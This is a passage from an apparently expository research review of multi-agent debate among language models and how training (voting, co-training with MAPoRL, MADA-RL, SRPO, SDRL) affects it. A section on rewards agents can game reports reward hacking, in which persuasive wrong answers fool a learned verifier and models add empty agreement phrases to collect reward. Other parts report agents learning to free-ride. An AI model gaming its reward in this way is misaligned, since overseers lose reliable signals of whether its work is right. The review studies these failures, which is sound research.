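Choi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They ran five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, on seven benchmarks. A single agent averaged 72.1%, the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8%, and a vote without discussion averaged 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Three copies of GPT-4 did about as well by voting as by debating.

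Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier studies favoured debate. With the answer-reading program from Du and colleagues, Qwen scored 67.0% on GSM8K by voting and 75.3% after debate. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, Qwen scored 94.0% by voting and 88.7% after debate. The older program had marked many right answers wrong because it couldn't find them in the text, and debate apparently made answers easier to find.

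### Private critique

Real agents can do more than count. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add what they call private critique: after reading the others' reasoning, an agent makes its own assessment and adds further weight to the answers it finds convincing. They use this extension to motivate a method for training one model both to answer and to revise. The update becomes

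$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + \beta_{t-1} + w\,c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of answers the agent has read, $w$ is the weight it gives to each, and $\beta_{t-1}$ is the weight its critique adds to each answer. Liu and colleagues assume the critique adds the same total weight, $m$, in every round.

Critique helps only if it favours the right answer more than the agent already did. The critique advantage, $\delta$, measures this:

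$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\beta^{(1)}\right] - m\,p$$

With $S$ for the agent's total weight before the update and $n$ for the number of answers it reads, their Theorem 3.4 gives the average change in belief under mean consistency:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] - p_{t-1} = \frac{\delta}{S + m + w\,n}$$

If the critique advantage is zero, belief does not change on average, as in the original model. Suppose the same five agents each start with a total weight of 10 and a belief of 60%. Each of the five answers adds a weight of 1, and critique adds a weight of 2, of which 1.6 goes to the right answer on average. The critique advantage is then 1.6 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, and one round raises belief by an average of 0.4 / (10 + 5 + 2), or about 2.4 percentage points. If every agent's critique splits exactly this way, a vote after the round is right 71.5% of the time, up from 68.3% before it.

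Later rounds add less because the agent's accumulated weight keeps growing. With the same critique advantage, the second round adds 1.7 points and the third adds 1.3. Ten rounds add about 10 points, half of them in the first three. Liu and colleagues show that the total gain grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, as long as the critique advantage stays above a positive minimum. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

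The example also shows how a better solver can become a worse debater. The critique advantage is $m(q - p)$, where $q$ is the share of critique weight that goes to the right answer, 80% in the example. If solo training raises the agent's own accuracy from 60% to 70% but leaves its critique unchanged, the critique advantage halves, and so does the benefit of a round, to 1.2 points. If accuracy reaches 80%, discussion adds nothing. At 90%, the agent loses 1.2 points in a round because its critique is now less reliable than its first answer, though it still finishes far ahead of an untrained agent.

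Choi and colleagues artificially biased debate towards the truth by having the program lock in an agent's answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for voting. This overstates what good judgement could achieve, because some questions had only two options, and an agent that changes its guess will soon hit the right one, which the program then keeps. Another version, which needs no answer key, let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. Its accuracy after five rounds was 75.2%, better than ordinary debate but still below voting.

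### When agents give the same answers

Voting and discussion both depend on agents that do not all make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective group size. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, a group of $N$ counts as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five voters count as about 1.7 independent voters, and adding more can never bring the total above 2. Discussion raises the correlation because the agents read the same responses. Together with the shrinking benefit of critique, this could plausibly explain why accuracy in many debates rises for a round or two and then falls.

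The formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size. It comes from an upper bound on the chance that the vote is wrong, $K / (N_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta^2)$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\Delta$ is the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. For five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, with two options, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The true chance of error is 31.7%. In this example, Choi and colleagues' main theorem applies only with more than 50 voters. Their version for small groups guarantees only that the vote of five is right at least 9.5% of the time.

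When the agents are copies of one model, their first answers to a given question are separate random draws, so the correlation in the formula starts at zero. But a model can give such consistent answers to each question that voting helps less across a whole test, much as it would if the answers were correlated. Suppose solo training raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, but on half the questions the model now always gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. Voting can help only on the other half, so the group's accuracy is 76.8% instead of 83.7%. The group keeps most of the benefit of training but loses about half of what voting would have added.

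Several studies suggest that solo reinforcement learning makes models more repetitive. Training most often rewards the correct solutions that a model already produces most often, which makes them even more likely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of competition problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model's single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, a sign that its solutions had become less varied.

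Other work reports the same pattern. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises studies in which trained models beat their starting models on one attempt but fell behind when both had many attempts. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), GRPO lowered all three measures of variety in a small Qwen 2.5 model's solutions on all six mathematics benchmarks. One measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K and from 0.42 to 0.32 on MATH-500. These scores compare lines of reasoning, so they do not show how often the final answers agreed. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) concludes that less varied answers sharply reduce the benefit of sampling a model repeatedly, which matters for voting.

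That paper also distinguishes between a model that never starts on a valid approach and one that starts but cannot finish. In a debate, a partner could help the first model by supplying the opening step. If training had narrowed the range of approaches the model tries on its own, discussion would then help it more.

This does not prove that solo training harms a small debating group, because a five-agent debate begins with five attempts and the losses appear when a model has many more. The narrowing is also avoidable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight practice attempts, its success rate over 256 attempts rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

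Variety among first answers may also matter less than it seems. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of different first answers with the later gain from debate in 26,624 cases. The correlation was 0.070 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.019 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are statistically significant, but variety explains less than 1% of the variance in gain. The correlations may be weak partly because the first answers varied little, since five copies of Qwen gave only 1.45 different answers on average.

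Deliberately choosing varied answers helped somewhat more. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and started the debate from the five that differed most. With Qwen, at least one of the five was right in 91.0% of cases, compared with 79.2% for five random answers. A correct starting answer helps only if the agents can recognise it, and final accuracy beat a plain majority vote on most benchmarks but not all.

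### Whether solo training improves critique

Solo training could plausibly improve an agent's critique. A model that can solve a problem is more likely to find the mistake in someone else's solution, and long practice at reasoning may teach it to check its steps. Solo training could also make its critique worse, because the model never sees another agent's work during training. It may learn to continue confidently from whatever text it is given, or to ignore its partners. In the belief model, an agent that ignores its partners has a large starting weight. With a total starting weight of 40 instead of 10, the same critique would move the agent in the example by 0.9 points a round instead of 2.4.

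*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested 15 open models in a setting close to debate, interrupting each model's correct reasoning with a misleading passage and checking whether it still reached the right answer. The best mathematics solver, AM-Thinking-32B, averaged 82.6% on the benchmarks but recovered only 33.4% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. These models differ in many ways besides skill, but in the paper's controlled training experiments, reinforcement learning kept improving recovery after supervised fine-tuning had stopped doing so. Solo training can therefore improve recovery, depending on the method.

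The misleading passages came from the model's own work on a different question. A debater faces a harder task, because a peer's wrong answer addresses the same question the debater is trying to solve. The test shows that a model can be good at solving problems and still be easily distracted, but it does not measure how well a model critiques answers in a debate.

### How well the model describes real debates

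Choi and colleagues tested the martingale claim by tracking the average accuracy of five agents from round to round. In most cases it barely changed. With Qwen on professional medicine questions, accuracy stayed at about 80%. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which would be unlikely in a process with no drift. In a more direct test on formal logic, they ran the next round five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

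As the paper numbers them, the plotted rounds begin after the first exchange, so they leave out the step in which agents first read each other's answers. A single agent's accuracy gives a rough starting point for that step. From there, Qwen's average on GSM8K fell from 87.1% to 77.4% after one exchange, while Llama's average on commonsense questions rose from 67.7% to 71.7%. A limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per response may have cut off some of the longer revisions. Even so, average accuracy seems to both rise and fall in real debates. Liu and colleagues' version predicts this if the critique advantage is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

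The assumption of identical agents also matters. Suppose an agent that is right 80% of the time debates one that is right 40% of the time, each with a total weight of 10, and both only count the two answers. After one round, the stronger agent drops to 76.7% and the weaker one rises to 43.3%, so their average stays at 60%. The consensus-seeking pairs that Chen and colleagues tested also scored close to the average of their two members. Solo training for only one member of a group could therefore be partly wasted. The same study found that models from different companies had the most to gain from a perfect way of combining their answers, but a model that only counts answers cannot achieve that gain.

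Some responses are also more persuasive than others, which counting ignores. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. Length can instead favor wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found in a case study of MATH-500 that wrong first responses averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. They suspect that the long wrong solutions dominated the discussion.

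*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models change their minds on forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. An ideal reasoner responds to new evidence, so its change of mind should not be predictable from its starting opinion alone. The models instead tended to become more convinced of whatever they already favoured, both when reasoning alone and when debating a copy of themselves. On forecasting questions, a stronger tendency to do this was associated with lower accuracy. If the same happens in mathematics, discussion would make a good solver more confident in its mistakes as well as its right answers.

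The results apply most clearly to questions with a fixed set of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the martingale need not hold for creative writing, where agents can produce something new and a judge scores its quality.

Liu and colleagues prove that belief rises if the critique advantage is positive. The most important gap is that their proposition headed "Training increases critique advantage" assumes training has already made it positive. The mathematics therefore explains why better critique would help, but experiments would have to show whether any kind of training produces it. Nobody has measured the weights in the formula for a real model, so the formula cannot predict how large the benefit will be.

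Liu and colleagues do report how often agents changed their answers, which is the closest observable measure. After solo training with DAPO, Qwen3 4B averaged 52.8% across four mathematics benchmarks with voting and 52.9% after one round of debate. These averages combine opposite effects on different benchmarks. On MATH-500, where a single attempt was right 82.9% of the time, 7.5% of the agents' answers went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. On the harder AMC 2023 competition, where a single attempt was right 71.9% of the time, 3.5% went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

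We would expect this pattern from an agent whose critique is decent but no better than its first answers to easy questions. However, without the same counts for Qwen3 4B before its solo training, we cannot tell whether that training improved its critique, weakened it or left it unchanged.

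## Training several models together by reinforcement learning

One way to improve agents' critiques of one another's answers is to have them practice in discussion. ACC-Collab trained its models this way one at a time, first the critic and then the actor. In co-training, two or more agents learn from the same discussions, so each has to adapt to partners that are also changing.

In *MAPoRL2*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a co-training method based on reinforcement learning. The version published at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, calls the method *MAPoRL*, short for multi-agent post-co-training with reinforcement learning. They go further than Estornell and colleagues, concluding that training individual models alone is not enough to produce effective collaboration. They support this conclusion with a small game and a set of experiments.

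### The collaboration game

In the game, two agents work on a question for several turns. In each turn, an agent either collaborates or acts independently. At first, collaborating brings a lower reward than acting independently, but once the agents have collaborated enough, both receive a higher reward, called synergy.

The shortest version has two turns, and synergy requires both agents to collaborate in the first. An agent that acts independently earns $R_{\text{ind}}$ in each turn. An agent that collaborates earns only $R_{\text{col}}$ in the first turn. In the second, it earns $R_{\text{syn}}$ if its partner also collaborated, and otherwise it goes back to earning $R_{\text{ind}}$. If the partner collaborates with probability $p$, collaborating pays at least as well as acting independently when

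$$R_{\text{col}} + p\,R_{\text{syn}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{ind}} \ \ge\ 2R_{\text{ind}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ \ge\ \frac{R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}}{R_{\text{syn}}-R_{\text{ind}}}$$

With rewards of 1 for synergy, 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for collaboration, the fraction is 0.2 / 0.4, or one half. An agent should therefore collaborate only if its partner does so at least half the time. If the partner collaborates 70% of the time, the agent's expected reward is 1.28 for collaborating and 1.2 for acting independently. If the partner collaborates 30% of the time, the expected reward for collaborating falls to 1.12, below the 1.2 for acting independently.

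For a partner that collaborates half the time, the condition becomes $R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$. This form follows from the derivation in Park and colleagues' appendix; their main text has the two rewards on the right swapped. The example is exactly on this boundary, since 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.

When only one agent learns, it cannot change its partner's behavior. If the partner always collaborates in 60% of games, the learner does best by collaborating in every game, but it reaches synergy in only 60% of them and gets an average reward of 1.24. If both agents learn, each has more incentive to collaborate as the other collaborates more, and both can reach a reward of 1.4.

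Co-training does not guarantee that outcome. If both agents start by collaborating 40% of the time, each earns more by collaborating less, so they both learn to work independently and earn 1.2 each. Neither then gains by switching to collaboration alone, because a lone collaborator earns 1.0. This is a reason to add bonuses for collaborating during training. Park and colleagues also simulate games of 10 and 20 turns, in which the fixed partner collaborates between 50% and 70% of the time.

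The game shows that an agent may learn not to collaborate when its partner collaborates too rarely, but the rest of the argument is built into the game's assumptions. Each agent can choose to collaborate at any time, so the game leaves out the difficulty of learning to recognise a partner's mistake. The game also fixes the reward for acting independently, which solo training is meant to raise. If solo training raised that reward from 0.6 to 0.8 and left the other rewards unchanged, two independent agents would earn 1.6 each, more than the 1.4 they could get from synergy, so they would be right not to collaborate.

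The game's single-agent training also differs from solo training, in which a model practises answering questions by itself. In the game, the single learner interacts with a partner, and its rewards depend on that partner. The comparison is therefore between training one participant in a discussion and training both.

### How MAPoRL trains its agents

MAPoRL uses the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. Training repeats four steps.

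1. The agents discuss a question for a fixed number of turns, three in the main experiments.
2. A verifier, which is a separate model trained to judge whether answers are right, scores every response in the discussion.
3. The program turns these scores into a reward for each response.
4. Each agent updates its parameters to make its better-rewarded responses more likely.

The reward in step three is what makes this collaboration training. Write $v_{t,i}$ for the verifier's score for agent $i$'s response in turn $t$, $A$ for the number of agents, $T$ for the number of turns and $\gamma$ for a discount that gives later turns less weight. Apart from a constant that keeps rewards on the same scale, the reward for a response is

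$$r_{t,i} \ \propto\ v_{t,i} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} v_{t',j}$$

The reward for a response combines its own score with the average score of everything that all the agents write afterwards. Park and colleagues call this an influence-aware reward.

Suppose two agents discuss a question for three turns, with no discount on later turns. One agent's first answer is wrong and scores 0.2, but it contains a step its partner lacked, and the two agents then average 0.8 in the second turn and 0.9 in the third. The reward for that first answer is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.63. If the first answer instead scores 0.9 but leaves both agents confused, and they average 0.4 in each later turn, its reward is 0.57. Rewarding the answer alone would reverse the ranking, with 0.2 for the wrong answer and 0.9 for the other.

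ACC-Collab also scores a message by what follows it, but it estimates the message's effect by simulating the next round several times, whereas MAPoRL uses the discussion that actually took place. MAPoRL's method needs less computation per message but gives a noisier estimate, because a good message can precede a bad discussion by chance.

For step four, MAPoRL uses a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. GRPO compares an answer with others to the same question, while PPO trains an additional model to predict the reward from the discussion so far. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower, and it limits how much one update can change the model. Each agent is trained this way on its own responses, so its past experience slowly goes out of date as its partners change.

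Park and colleagues add two optional bonuses, one for revising an answer well after reading the other agents' answers and one for influencing the other agents' revisions well. These bonuses reward collaboration before an agent's partners have learned to respond to it.

Training several models together is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, estimates that generating multi-agent interactions for training costs 10 to 100 times as much as generating interactions for a single agent. Liu and colleagues cite this expense and the difficulty of deploying several specialised models as reasons to train one model instead.

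### What the trained models gained

The experiments mainly used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K and ANLI. ANLI questions ask whether one statement follows from another, and people wrote them to mislead language models.

Untrained models gained little or nothing from additional turns, while co-trained models became more accurate over the course of the discussion. This difference could come from better knowledge of the task, since the co-trained models had trained on similar questions, but two further tests make that less likely.

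In the transfer test, Park and colleagues trained models on ANLI discussions and tested them on GSM8K. At the third turn, the trained models scored 72.0%, compared with 64.0% for untrained ones. Judging whether one statement follows from another should teach a model very little about school arithmetic, so the 8-point difference suggests that the trained models learned something more general.

Without any discussion, the untrained model scored 60.9% on the GSM8K questions, and two trained versions scored 60.4% and 61.1%. Co-training had left initial accuracy almost unchanged. This also makes it less likely that training simply taught the models to reason at greater length or to put their answers in a format that the scoring program could read, because either should have raised the scores without discussion too.

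These two results are good evidence that training can increase the debate gain. They are stronger evidence than the ACC-Collab results, in which the trained actor was already more accurate before the discussion began. It is less certain that the models learned to assess each other's reasoning. The sample prompts in an appendix show agents the verifier's scores for their own and their peers' answers, so an agent could improve by learning to adopt the answer with the highest score.

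This could account for a large gain even if neither agent checks its partner's work. Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently. On 48% of questions, exactly one will be right. Park and colleagues report that their verifiers were 91% to 92% accurate. If the higher-scored answer is right in 91% of those cases, two agents that always choose it will end at 80%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would disagree less often. But even if exactly one agent were right on only 24% of questions, following the scores would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%.

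The untrained models may have received the same scores without being able to use them. If so, the question-only control would give the same result, because there are no scores to read without a discussion. Hiding the scores or replacing them with random numbers would show how much of the gain depends on them. Learning to use a reliable signal is a different skill from critique, and it is useful only where such a signal is provided.

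### The missing comparison with solo reinforcement learning

To show that solo training is insufficient, an experiment needs a solo-trained group. The natural choice would be the same model, trained with PPO and the same verifier on the same questions, but rewarded only for its own first answers. Park and colleagues report no such baseline in their experiments or appendices, so their claim about training models alone rests on the game and on an experiment with imitation.

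In that experiment, models were fine-tuned to imitate transcripts of good discussions, and accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points in one comparison and 11.4 in another. The result is a useful warning about the easiest way to train for collaboration, which is to collect good discussions and imitate them. These transcripts contain no examples of the same agents being misled, so a model could learn to produce confident corrections without learning when a correction is needed.

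However, ordinary imitation of good responses seldom causes a fall this large, and it raised accuracy after discussion in most of Estornell and colleagues' tests. The transcripts here may have been too few, or too unlike what the model would normally write. More importantly, the experiment does not test solo training, because the models imitated discussions selected for their quality, which is a form of collaboration training. The result favours reinforcement learning over imitation as a way to teach discussion.

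A later study, *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), comes close to providing the missing baseline. The researchers trained three generators, which answer a question alone, and three critics, which read the generators' answers and write their own. All six models started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used GRPO and updated only small added sets of parameters, a technique called LoRA. They trained the generators first and the critics second, so the method trains for collaboration but does not co-train the generators and critics.

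Pulici and colleagues then put copies of other models into the same six roles. Two of these models, DeepScaleR and STILL-3, were trained from the same starting model by solo reinforcement learning. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over ten runs. Debate accuracy is the average for the three critics, without a vote.

| Model | Alone | After debate | Gain | Questions corrected by critics |
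|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1 | 39.9 | 3.8 | 18.5 |
| STILL-3 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 3.7 | 17.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 39.3 | 44.3 | 5.0 | 16.9 |
| STILL-3, retrained with LoRA | 36.3 | 41.3 | 5.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepScaleR, retrained with LoRA | 36.9 | 40.5 | 3.6 | 18.3 |
| MADA-RL | 36.7 | 41.9 | 5.2 | 19.6 |

Solo training clearly raised accuracy after debate, by 3.2 points with STILL-3 and 4.4 with DeepScaleR. This contradicts the strong form of the claim for these models. Both groups also finished ahead of the group trained for debate with MADA-RL, but their training had used much more data and updated all their parameters. When Pulici and colleagues retrained them with LoRA, both fell slightly behind MADA-RL, but only DeepScaleR's deficit was statistically significant.

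The gains from debate are harder to tell apart. Debate improved MADA-RL's score by 1.4 points more than the starting model's, and DeepScaleR's by 1.2 points more. Each difference is about twice its standard error, so the evidence that training for debate increased the gain is barely stronger than the evidence that DeepScaleR's solo training did.

MADA-RL's critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate in the comparison. Pulici and colleagues treat this as evidence that the critics had learned to correct mistakes. But this rate is a share of all questions, so a model that makes fewer mistakes alone has fewer to correct. Dividing the rate by the share of questions each model gets wrong alone gives about 31% for MADA-RL, 29% for the starting model and 28% for DeepScaleR. MADA-RL still leads, but by less. Open-RS2, another solo-trained model in the study, corrected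 19.3% of questions and still finished the debate at 39.4%, below the starting model. It must have lost more right answers, which are not included in the correction rate.

The critics' reward was meant to encourage correction. Apart from a small bonus for brevity, a critic's training signal was

$$2\,(\text{critic correct} - \text{share of generators correct})$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one generator in three is right, a right answer from the critic scores +1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. If all three are right, the scores are 0 and −2. The critic therefore learns most from rescuing a question that the generators got wrong and from spoiling one they got right.

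Subtracting the generators' accuracy, though, lowers the reward for every answer the critic could give to a question by the same amount, so the critic still does best by being right as often as possible. The subtraction changes only how strongly each question affects training. This may be why replacing it with the ordinary GRPO calculation lowered performance by only 0.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

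### Free-riding and dependence on a training partner

Agents that learn together can also learn to rely on each other in ways that fail elsewhere. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in games and in a small debate experiment.

One of their examples is almost the reverse of the MAPoRL game. Two agents both receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them does the work, but working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. If only one works, it ends with 0.6 and the free-rider with 1. Neither has a reason to change, because the worker would get nothing if it stopped and the free-rider would lose 0.4 if it started. The pair does well by any measure of its joint reward, but a free-rider paired with another free-rider gets nothing.

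Qu and colleagues found this behaviour in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two agents earned shared rewards for carrying onions to a pot, and each received a small penalty for its own movements. In each of 30 training runs with independent PPO, in which each agent applies PPO to its own experience, one agent learned to stay still and let the other work. When they paired agents from different runs, some pairs consisted of two idle agents and performed very badly. In a game of tag, agents also performed well with their training partners and much worse with new ones.

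The proposed remedy is to train each agent with an adversary in place of its partner. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the real partner. If $U(x, p)$ is agent $x$'s expected reward with a partner that behaves like $p$, and $q$ is the real partner's behaviour, the agent maximises

$$\min_{p}\left[\,U(x,p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, q)\right]$$

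Here KL measures how far $p$ is from $q$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent guards against changes in its partner's behaviour. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the adversary's penalty for departing from the real partner's behaviour is so large that training is almost ordinary co-training. With a larger $\tau$, the adversary can behave more like a partner that stops working, which makes free-riding risky for the agent. Qu and colleagues call the method SRPO. In Overcooked, it eliminated free-riding and raised rewards even with the training partner. In tag, it did slightly worse with the training partner and much better with new ones.

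The debate experiment used four Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Two agents discussed GSM8K problems for three rounds. In a partner swap between models of different sizes, SRPO increased the share of problems that both agents got right in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points. The pairing of the 0.6 and 4 billion parameter models improved most, from 71.1% to 84.8%. The researchers also paired each trained model with an untrained Llama 3.2 1B and measured the trained model's accuracy.

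| Trained model | Independent PPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.1 | 91.7 |

Qu and colleagues report that the two methods were similarly accurate before discussion, and that SRPO was slightly less accurate after discussion with the partner it had trained with. The improvement with new partners therefore seems to come from how the models handle discussion.

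The smallest model's accuracy depended heavily on its partner. After training with independent PPO, it scored 37.8% when paired with the untrained Llama. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, both agents were right on 84.6% of problems, so the small model was right on at least that many. It could hardly have solved so many alone and must often have adopted its partner's answers. The dependence remained after training with SRPO, where the corresponding figures were 40.5% and 87.3%. Deferring to a strong partner is sensible for a very weak model, but the habit becomes harmful when the partner is weak too.

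This is suggestive evidence that ordinary co-training makes debaters rely too much on familiar partners, though it is weaker than the evidence from the games. The published scores compare SRPO with independent PPO among new partners, but they do not show how far a debater's accuracy falls when it leaves its training partner. The swaps changed the partner's ability as well as its identity. The experiment also did not test an untrained or solo-trained model in the same pairings, so it cannot show whether co-training made the models more fragile. Qu and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

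Debaters in the GSM8K experiment were not individually penalized for effort, so the explanation from Overcooked does not apply directly. But agents can stop contributing even without such a penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a planner that divides up a problem and a reasoner that carries out the steps. The two share parameters and train on a reward for the final answer. During training with an existing method called ReMA, the reasoner came to contribute little, often repeating the planner's text or leaving its turn blank. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterward. A prompt that discouraged empty contributions raised it to 75.6%.

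Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each discussion's learning signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn discussion both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter one receives twice the weight. Training therefore favours messages that end the discussion early, as blank or repetitive messages tend to do. The researchers argue that short failures are also penalised lightly, but the same division should penalise each turn of a short failure more heavily, so the bias is clearest among successful discussions. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. MAPoRL should avoid this particular bias because its discussions have a fixed number of turns.

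A reward for later success can also credit an agent that contributed nothing or made an error. *MarsRL* (2025) gives an example with three roles. A solver finds the right answer, a verifier wrongly reports a mistake in it, and a corrector ignores the report and keeps the right answer. If all three share the reward for the final answer, training reinforces the false report. *MarsRL* instead rewards each agent by comparing its own output with a reference answer.

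The influence-aware reward in MAPoRL has a milder version of this weakness. Suppose that in the second turn of a three-turn discussion, an agent raises a false objection and gives a wrong answer that scores 0.1. Its partner is not persuaded, and both agents score 0.9 in the last turn. Without a discount, the objection earns (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5. A right answer there would have earned 0.9, so the agent still has an incentive to answer correctly. But the objection receives far more credit than it deserves, and such errors average out only over many discussions.

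### Rewards that agents can game

A learned verifier can also lead to reward hacking, because reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the score, and a persuasive response can score well without being right. Park and colleagues document this in an appendix. Their verifier is built on the same base model as the agents, so it may miss the same errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this arrangement as an open problem because the model and its verifier can drift together until the reward carries no useful information. The only remedy it identifies is a verifier from a different model family, and it describes that remedy as brittle.

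Checking answers against a known solution avoids this problem, but agents may still learn to skip the discussion. Zhu and colleagues encountered this in January 2026 while training Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. They trained the models on single revisions, in which a model read a question, its own earlier answer and the other agents' responses, then answered again with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and the confidence was justified. During training, the models stopped commenting on their peers' reasoning and wrote only a final answer.

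To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a reward for conversational cues such as "I agree", "but I think", "convinced" and "skeptical". A right answer earned 10 points, well-judged confidence 3 and these cues 5. A response in the wrong format lost 30.

The cues are a poor measure of engagement. A model can add "I agree" or "I am skeptical" to any answer without reading what comes before it, and this is easier to learn than checking a proof. Leaving confidence aside, a wrong answer with a cue earns 5 points and a right answer without one earns 10. The reward still favors correct answers, but a cue adds 5 points whether or not the model uses its peers' arguments. Rewarding phrases such as "I agree" could also encourage the excessive agreement that has damaged other debates.

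The original silence about the other responses is also ambiguous, because a language model can use text without mentioning it. A model that gives only a final answer may have compared the other responses carefully, copied the most common answer, or ignored its peers. In all three cases, the response no longer contained reasoning, so the next agent in a debate with several rounds has nothing to check.

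The accuracy results do not show clearly whether the cues helped. In debates that started from deliberately varied answers, full training raised Qwen's average across six benchmarks from 74.9% to 76.0% and Llama's from 69.5% to 70.8%. Without the confidence reward, Qwen averaged 74.0% and Llama 70.0%. These averages, calculated from the published scores, suggest that learning to express and use confidence produced most of the small improvement. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for models trained with the confidence reward but without the reward for cues.

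Zhang, Li and colleagues measured contribution more directly. They blocked the model's access to an earlier message and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. If the predictions barely changed, the earlier message had little influence, however polite or critical its wording. By this measure, the reasoner's influence in the planner and reasoner system shrank during training. Their full method rewards this kind of influence, and also rewards the reasoner for discarding its earlier work when that leads to a better answer. It reached 78.4% on MATH-500.

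Influence alone is also an unsafe target for debate, because an agent that abandons a right answer whenever its partner objects is highly influenced by that partner. A useful test would replace a peer's sound argument with a flawed one and check whether the model changes its answer only for the sound one. The correction and retention rates measure the same distinction across many questions, and a model cannot raise both by adding a phrase.

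## Training one model both to answer and to revise

Co-training several models takes a lot of compute, and the models can come to depend on one another. Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), developed by Liu and colleagues, needs less compute because it trains one model on conflicts between its own answers and then runs copies of it as a debating group. Unlike the ACC-Collab and MAPoRL experiments, the SDRL experiments include a baseline in which the same models are trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions, but without any practice in discussion.

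### How self-debate training works

Each step of training has five parts.

1. The model answers each of 256 mathematics questions eight times. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. As in DAPO, the program replaces questions on which all eight answers earn the same reward.
2. For 128 of the questions, the program picks two of the eight answers.
3. It puts the pair into a new prompt, laid out as a conversation. One answer appears as the model's own and the other as another agent's. The prompt asks the model to find the points of conflict, identify the specific errors, switch or defend its answer, and write out a full solution.
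4. The model responds to this prompt eight times, or four times in the case of the smallest model. These second answers also earn +1 or −1.
5. One update makes the better first answers and the better second answers more likely.

The program scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Suppose three of the eight first answers to a question are right, and six of the eight second answers. A right first answer then scores about +1.29 and a wrong one −0.77, while a right second answer scores only about +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. Once reading two solutions has made a question easy, training mainly discourages the model from being misled. As training went on, more questions had only right second answers. Those answers gave the model nothing to learn from, so most of the practice in revising came early.

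SDRL trains the model to read other solutions, but not to write solutions that help a partner. Unlike ACC-Collab and MAPoRL, it does not reward a message for its effect on the partner.

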